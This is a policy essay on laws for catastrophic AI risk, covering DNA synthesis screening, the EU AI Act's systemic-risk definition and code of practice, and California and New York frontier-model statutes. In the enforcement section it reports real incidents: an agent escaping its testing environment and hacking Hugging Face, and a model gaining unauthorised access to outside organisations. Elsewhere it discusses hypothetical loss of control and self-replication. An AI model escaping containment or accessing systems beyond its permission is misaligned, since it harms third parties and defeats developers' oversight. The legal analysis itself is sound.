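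There is less agreement on what the duty should achieve. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, found that researchers had done significant work on evaluating the risks but that practical steps to reduce them were underdeveloped. An August 2026 RAND report proposed nine strategies for different kinds of attacker, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Until regulators know which measures work, they can more easily justify a duty to report than a duty to obtain a licence.

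### Controlling DNA synthesis instead

Some specialists would rather regulate the companies that make DNA. A dangerous sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical genetic material, and most laboratories order that material from commercial suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. Screening orders also avoids the problem of defining an AI tool, because a supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence regardless of who or what designed it.

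Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an older idea than modern AI. Scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically in 2002, and private companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 called for a stronger framework, which the White House science office released in April 2024. The framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its standards.

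The framework's first stage covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that a second stage, planned for 13 October 2026, would have reduced the minimum to 50 and covered sequences known to contribute to disease even if they did not come from a listed agent. But the revocation of the Biden order left the framework's status uncertain, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the guidance suppliers needed had still not appeared less than two weeks before the second stage was due.

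The replacement DNA screening policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

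The policy does not bind people who spend their own money. Around a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills would extend screening to the private market. S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). H.R. 10197 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

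Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require it. AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that would mostly regulate another industry, but leaders of US DNA manufacturers signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

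Even a good US law would leave gaps. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would adopt US rules to keep their American customers, who account for roughly 30–40% of purchases. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, which could still leave almost one in five not doing both.

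Design tools also make screening harder. Software that compares orders with a list of known pathogens may miss a new sequence with the same harmful function, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built on lists could quickly become obsolete. NTI wants Congress to authorise government testing of screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Testers would need to know what the newest tools can produce, and requiring developers to report on their tools is one of the few ways to find out before release.

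## The EU AI Act and its category of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale danger from the most advanced general-purpose models. Lawyers and economists had mostly used the term about banks. None of the Act's 68 definitions contains the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". The definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights as well as loss of life, and it sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

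### Tiers for uses and a separate chapter for models

Legislators modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, as Carey explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). Most of the Act classifies AI systems by their use. People usually describe four tiers of risk, although "limited" and "minimal" are informal labels.

| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images | Nobody may sell or use the system in the EU | February 2025 |
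| High-risk | Recruitment, credit scoring, border control, critical infrastructure, medical devices | The system must meet safety requirements | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Most other software, such as spam filters | No specific duties | |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The newest prohibition covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

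The Act classes a tool for sorting job applications as high-risk because of what it does, however capable the underlying model is. Classifying by use suits a product with one purpose but works poorly for a general-purpose model. The same model can sort job applications, write software and explain how a virus spreads, so no single risk tier fits the model itself.

The Commission, the EU's executive body, had not included rules for such models in its original proposal. ChatGPT appeared almost two years later, while the Act was still being negotiated. Carey describes how legislators discussed "foundation models" and "frontier models" before settling on "general-purpose AI model" and giving these models their own rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models "with systemic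 risk" have further duties. Carey points out that this part of the Act abandons the graded approach of the tiers, since a model either belongs to the systemic-risk category or doesn't.

### Article 3(65), clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines systemic risk in one long sentence. Several of its clauses could each lead to legal dispute.

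The Act separately defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It sets no minimum for either and gives no formula for combining them. If a developer multiplied the two, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive would come to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-ten chance of an accident that killed 50 people would come to five. A developer using this method could not dismiss extinction merely for being unlikely, as it might try to do under California's requirement that a risk be "material".

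A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, as in the Bletchley Declaration, and legislators don't have to amend the Act when a better model appears.

But the word "specific" is awkward here. Suppose that only the three best models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The danger is specific to high-impact capabilities, so it can be systemic. If dozens of cheap models can do the same two years later, the danger is no longer systemic on a literal reading, even though it is more widespread. In a question-and-answer page, the European Commission reads the definition more broadly and also counts risks from other models "that have an equivalent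 impact".

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This condition reflects one of the Act's aims, which is to make the EU's internal market work better, though it looks odd in a definition meant to cover biological weapons. Human extinction would meet the condition, but a smaller disaster on another continent might kill thousands of people and barely affect trade in Europe.

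That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning roughly how widely people use them, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A harm that has never happened can therefore count if it is reasonably foreseeable. People disagree about whether extinction by AI passes that test. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they would find it hard to argue that it doesn't. Meta's leaders could argue this more easily because they didn't sign.

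The negative effects must fall on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Because this list has no casualty threshold, it covers outcomes that American definitions leave out. If an AI system took lasting control of a country's institutions without killing anyone or damaging property, the takeover would meet neither Congress's definition of existential risk nor California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it would plainly harm fundamental rights and society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination by a popular chatbot might also harm both. The definition puts the two cases in one category and does not rank them.

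The definition ends by requiring that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model. A hidden flaw in a model that 10,000 firms rely on fits this wording well. A terrorist getting help from a chatbot once fits it less well, as does a model escaping from its developer's computers before any customer has used it.

### Article 51 and the 10^25 presumption

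The European Commission's *Article 51* makes classification depend mainly on capability, so a model can enter the systemic-risk category without anyone showing that it poses a systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. It does this using criteria in an annex, which Carey says include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the amount of computing and the model's autonomy.

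Evaluating capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so the Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). By the same rule of thumb as in the DNA example, its training requires:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

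The model exceeds the EU threshold by 20% but would need about eight times as much computing to reach California's threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model's particular characteristics should keep it out of the category.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A company might train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, use only 5 × 10^24 operations, and match the larger model at dangerous tasks. California's definition would not cover the smaller model, but the Commission could designate it if it was still a general-purpose model. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary, for example because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

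Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 3(65) matters most here because it determines which dangers the provider must look for. Whether a model belongs in the category is a separate question from which risks its provider must assess, and confusion between the two later caused a political row.

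### What Recital 110 adds

The Act mentions weapons and loss of control in Recital 110, one of the numbered preamble paragraphs that explain its purposes, but not in Articles 3(65) or 51. The recital gives a long, open-ended list of examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It also covers models that copy themselves, models that lower the barriers to chemical or biological weapons and, in the European Commission's paraphrase, "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". The Bletchley Declaration, issued seven months before legislators signed the Act, uses almost the same words about control.

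Recitals are not binding. Under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, judges may use them to interpret an unclear provision, but recitals cannot create a duty or override the operative text. They resemble the findings in a US statute. If legislators had deleted self-replication and loss of control from Recital 110, providers' formal duties would have been the same, but a provider that wanted to leave those dangers out of its assessment would have had a better argument, because "safety" and "the society as a whole" are vague enough to support several readings.

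The recital is not legally binding, but the experts who turned the Act's general duty into practical guidance relied on it.

### Four named risks and a process for the rest

The Act allows providers to demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drew up the first code for general-purpose models, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It appeared in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists four "specified" risks that signatories must assess for every model in the systemic-risk category:

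- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive
- loss of control: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems
- harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

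Samwald and colleagues cite Recital 110 and international approaches as part of the basis for this choice. None of the four entries has a casualty threshold. The loss-of-control entry is the closest the EU rules come to naming existential risk. Under it, loss of control is itself the danger, whether or not anyone dies. Under California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, a model's evasion of control counts only if the resulting harm could pass the state's threshold.

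To identify other systemic risks, signatories first compile a list based on five types of risk, which match the interests in Article 3(65). They draw on examples that include privacy, democratic processes, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. They then examine each risk's sources and nature. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. Signatories also consider how fast the harm could arise and whether anyone could reverse it, but a risk need not be fast or irreversible to qualify.

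The code gives signatories discretion over some risks, such as discrimination in hiring. A signatory has to consider this risk, because the code lists non-discrimination among its examples. But it could then drop the risk on the grounds that much weaker models discriminate too, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It couldn't drop cyberattacks for the same reason, however good weaker models became at them, because the code already classifies them as a systemic risk.

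After identifying a risk, the signatory develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It must do this before putting the model on the market, normally with tests by independent outside evaluators as well as its own. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them in a framework that it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. So although the code names loss of control as a risk, it does not specify what probability of it would be unacceptable.

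In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Some of the smaller signatories probably train no models near the 10^25 threshold, so the chapter may not yet affect them. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

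A provider that refuses to sign the code still has the underlying duties. Under Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for example, could argue that it need not assess harmful manipulation, but it would have to persuade the Commission under the Act's general definition of systemic risk.

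### The row over fundamental rights

An earlier draft of the code had instead split risks into one list that providers must assess and another, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, that they could choose to consider. In March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote in protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led negotiations on the Act for Parliament. Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments in the final talks, also signed.

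The negotiators argued that they had never meant the assessment of these risks to be voluntary. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights alongside health and security. They also cited case law holding that only the legislature can make the essential rules of an EU law. They thought the drafters had confused the test for classifying a model as posing systemic risk with the risks its provider must then assess. In their view, a model qualified because of its capability or reach, and its provider then had to assess every kind of systemic risk, with no further test of severity. They worried about providers whose models might take extreme political positions or help a foreign government manipulate an election.

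They were surely right that a code could not make fundamental rights optional when the Act's definition includes them. Their objection to any further narrowing is less convincing, because the definition requires a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and the code's drafters could hardly ignore that word.

The final code dropped the voluntary list. It made fundamental rights one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, and its entry on harmful manipulation refers to both fundamental rights and democratic processes. But discrimination and privacy are not among the four specified risks, so a signatory can still examine them and decide that they are not systemic. CSET similarly describes four risks that providers must always assess and others that they are expected to identify.

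The Commission's reading of the Act may be a little broader than the code's. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the code's four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Too vague, too narrow, or both

Carey argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models might do. In finance, the term usually means the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Financial regulators can study real cases such as the 2008 crisis, but AI has no comparable record. Carey concludes that the Act leaves important decisions about what the risk consists of to the companies that create it. He also describes a gap between models and the products built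 with them. A product may cause the harm, but it escapes close oversight unless its use falls into one of the Act's predefined high-risk categories.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find the AI Act's definition of systemic risk too narrow. They see no reason why manipulation, discrimination or false output on a huge scale should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. A small model inside many pieces of critical infrastructure might do more damage than a large one that few people use. Several ordinary models might also fail together because their developers trained them on similar data. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists categories of risk for online platforms and applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

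Both criticisms can be right, since Article 3(65) covers a broad range of harms but only a narrow set of models. The narrowness probably matters less for extinction, because most accounts of how AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control involve very capable systems, which a definition tied to the frontier should usually cover. A more serious problem is that Article 3(65) doesn't mention irreversibility, and the code lists it only as a contributing factor. Hacker and colleagues treat irreversibility as one of the main dimensions of systemic risk, and it separates an existential catastrophe from a terrible one that people can recover from.

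The code partly addresses the complaint that companies define the risk, because a signatory cannot leave out any of the four specified risks. The signatory still chooses the scenarios, sets the criteria for acceptable risk and supplies most of the evidence. In a November 2026 open letter, civil-society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check such evidence. They complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

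The Act's history provides the best defence of a broad term. The Commission's original proposal relied on lists of uses, and legislators had to rework it when ChatGPT showed that the lists missed something important. A statute that named only the dangers known in 2024 could fail in the same way. The European Commission points out that it can change the Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Experts can also add a fifth specified risk to the code. California would have to amend its closed definition to cover a new cause of catastrophe.

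Flexibility is only a partial defence. Article 51 lets the Commission change thresholds and benchmarks, but only legislators can change the words of Article 3(65). Experts can extend the code without a vote in Parliament, but they can also cut it back, as the March 2025 draft showed. Flexibility therefore helps only if the people who use it want the law to cover at least as much as it does now.

### Enforcement since August 2026

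The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrective steps and imposing fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

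By then the Commission had real incidents to ask about. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

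Virkkunen announced a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, sent on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but had learned of some cases from the press. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

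Press accounts differ on how far the inquiry has gone. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was already investigating both companies in October. But in November Virkkunen called requests for information the first step and said the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun.

The inquiry may depend on an exemption rather than on the meaning of systemic risk. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts testing from the Act. If they are right, a model that broke out of a test before release was not legally a general-purpose model at the time, so it could not have posed a systemic risk under the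 Act, regardless of what it did to other companies' computers.

The exemption would be a weaker defence for a model already on sale, since further tests would not come "before" its release. The code also requires signatories to assess risks during development, though it cannot extend the Act. Recital 97 supports the Commission too, by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But if a court found the exemption clear, the recital could not override it.

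## State laws that count deaths and dollars: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to plan for catastrophic risk, which the laws define by the number of casualties and the amount of damage. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets no number of deaths at which a risk becomes systemic. The three state laws draw heavily on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's definition was vaguer than theirs, and it imposed much heavier duties.

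### Critical harm in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in President Biden's executive order. It would also have covered some fine-tuned versions of those models. Its central term was "critical harm". Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had to cause or "materially enable" one of the following:

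- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, resulting in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime
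- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The bill never defined "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. The entry on weapons also had no dollar figure, so it would not have covered a radiological bomb that killed few people but made a business district unusable for years. Such an attack might still have counted under the last entry, as a grave harm of comparable severity. That entry would have let the law cover dangers nobody had foreseen, but it also made it harder for developers to know what to test for.

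Legislators considered extinction but did not write it into the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The most serious dangers named in the bill's findings were weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons.

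Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, or using such a model for much beyond training and testing. It also required them to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have an independent audit every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the list of covered models, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

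The vagueness of "mass casualties" mattered more in this bill than it would in a reporting law, because the definition helped decide whether a company could sell its product. The Attorney General could also seek penalties for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. These were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the caps were $10 million and $30 million, and for a model that cost $1 billion they were ten times as high.

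### What Newsom objected to

The bill met vocal pushback from Silicon Valley (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the world's AI hub. Supporters thought critics exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That describes the protocol fairly but leaves out the bill's ban on some releases.

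Most of the objections Newsom (2024) raised in *SB 1047 Veto Message* concerned which models the bill covered. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he did not mention the definition of critical harm, the $500 million threshold or the phrase "mass casualties".

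He came closest to addressing the bill's duties when he complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He didn't say which standards were too stringent, and he didn't mention the shutdown requirement, the audits or the ban on risky releases. He also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That could be an objection to naming a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, but he directed it at the framework as a whole.

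An earlier version of the bill would have addressed the governor's objection about small models. It also covered models that could be expected to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024, however little computing their developers used. Wiener's side later gave up that provision. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post from the time, describes the amendments that removed it and added the $100 million minimum.

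### SB 53, clause by clause

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. With his next bill, SB 53, Wiener tried to turn those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

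SB 53 replaced the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". A danger meets the definition only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the harm arises from a single incident and a listed cause. *California's SB 53*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the threshold and the causes as alternatives, which would make the definition much broader than it is.

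The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". It also leaves each large developer to set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become worrying, so the developer makes the first judgement about what is material. A court would consider that judgement only if the Attorney General brought a case.

A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only or main cause. If a terrorist group with a chemist, a laboratory and money uses a model to get past one difficult step in making a nerve agent, the model may well have contributed materially, even though people did everything else.

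Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if no one dies. The act's financial threshold excludes any loss in the value of equity. If an autonomous cyberattack did $200 million of damage to a company's systems and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

California's SB 53 lists three causes of catastrophic harm: expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the choice. The working group had advised legislators to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could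 already do with older technology. For example, a search engine can lead someone to papers about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine what the papers contain and guide that person through making a pathogen. The committee reasoned that each listed cause had previously needed an expert. That reasoning fits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control, because evading control is not really a task that experts used to perform.

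SB 53 excludes risks from information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. This exclusion also follows from the idea of marginal risk, but it leaves room for argument. If a model assembles twenty scattered public facts into one working protocol, a developer could say that all the information was public, and the Attorney General could answer that it was not public in a substantially similar form. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added the exclusions for public information and federal activity.

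### How "dangerous capabilities" disappeared

The bill changed a good deal in its last months. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, shows that an earlier version used the term "critical risk". The same Assembly committee's July analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), shows that by then a catastrophic risk had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined in a separate list.

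| Element | July 2025 draft | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property, ignoring equity |
| Events | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Capacity to give expert-level help | Giving expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Capacity to conduct or assist in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
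| Crimes | Capacity to commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Capacity to evade the developer or user | Evading the developer or user |

The amendments folded the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and changed the wording from what a model can do to what it does. The change probably matters little in practice. A catastrophic risk is still a risk of future events, so the developer must still consider what the model could do, which it can test in a laboratory before any harmful conduct occurs. The published framework must also describe how the developer decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

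The other changes matter more, because California's definition now mostly leaves out misuse by human hackers, one of the most common worries about frontier models. If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network, people directed every step of the attack, and 120 patients died, the July draft would have covered the case, because the deaths exceed its threshold of 100 and it included models that only assisted in a cyberattack. The enacted definition probably does not cover it, because people supervised the conduct throughout. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model had given precise instructions for it and a court accepted 120 deaths as mass casualties.

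Dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" has a similar effect. A model that escaped its user's control and stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year would do $2 billion of damage. The July draft would have counted the thefts as one scheme, but under the act a developer could argue that they were 200 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

### What the definition obliges a developer to do

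The act places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, including their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security and the dangers of using their own models internally. They must follow the framework and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger.

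Smaller frontier developers must publish a much less detailed report and report critical safety incidents, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. On its face, then, the act requires a company with $400 million in revenue to report a fatal loss of control but sets no fine for failing to do so.

These duties are the same whatever an assessment finds. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer can conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, disclose that conclusion and still release the model, as long as its own framework allows the release.

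SB 53 casts some doubt on how much the reasons in Newsom's veto message mattered. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only large models. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company revenue, although his own working group had warned against generic tests like this. In the September analysis, three trade groups quoted the warning and pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a highly capable model. Newsom signed the bill despite their objection. Its duties differed from SB 1047's far more than its scope did, so they probably explain more of his change of mind, along with the bill's use of a report he had commissioned.

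### New York's two versions

While California was redrafting, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It kept SB 1047's term "critical harm" but replaced "mass casualties" with the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Damage of at least $1 billion also qualified. In either case, the harm had to come through a CBRN weapon or through an AI model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

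The definition of critical harm did not list loss of control as a cause. When testing a model, developers had to consider whether it could evade control in a way that made critical harm more likely, but harm counted as critical only if it came through a weapon or a crime.

The definition was also strict about harm in which a human took the last step. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced it. The "probable consequence" test is much harder to meet than California's "materially contribute" test, because a company with hundreds of millions of users may foresee that one of them will someday attempt an attack and still deny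 that any particular release makes an attack probable.

The first RAISE Act imposed duties similar to those in SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have set the same maximums for a model that cost $100 million. The RAISE Act also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing and were trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. This partly addressed Newsom's concern about smaller models.

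The New York bill's sponsors presented its requirements as modest. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, State Senator Andrew Gounardes called it the kind of "commonsense safeguard" people would expect from any company with a potentially dangerous product. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes a defender who said the bill required even less of companies than they had already promised.

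Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to the bill and reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She reached a compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, and signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. The amending act, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the whole article that contained the first version and replaces it with a new one.

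The new text uses the term catastrophic risk and follows California's law in most respects. MultiState lists safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures among the law's key provisions, does not mention a ban on release, and reports that the fines are lower than in the original. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but New York gives them 72 hours. New York also has its own office for the law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that this new office, in the Department of Financial Services, will run the law and can make rules under it. From 2028 the office will also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department may pass incident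 reports to other authorities, including the attorney general.

### Illinois and the annual audit

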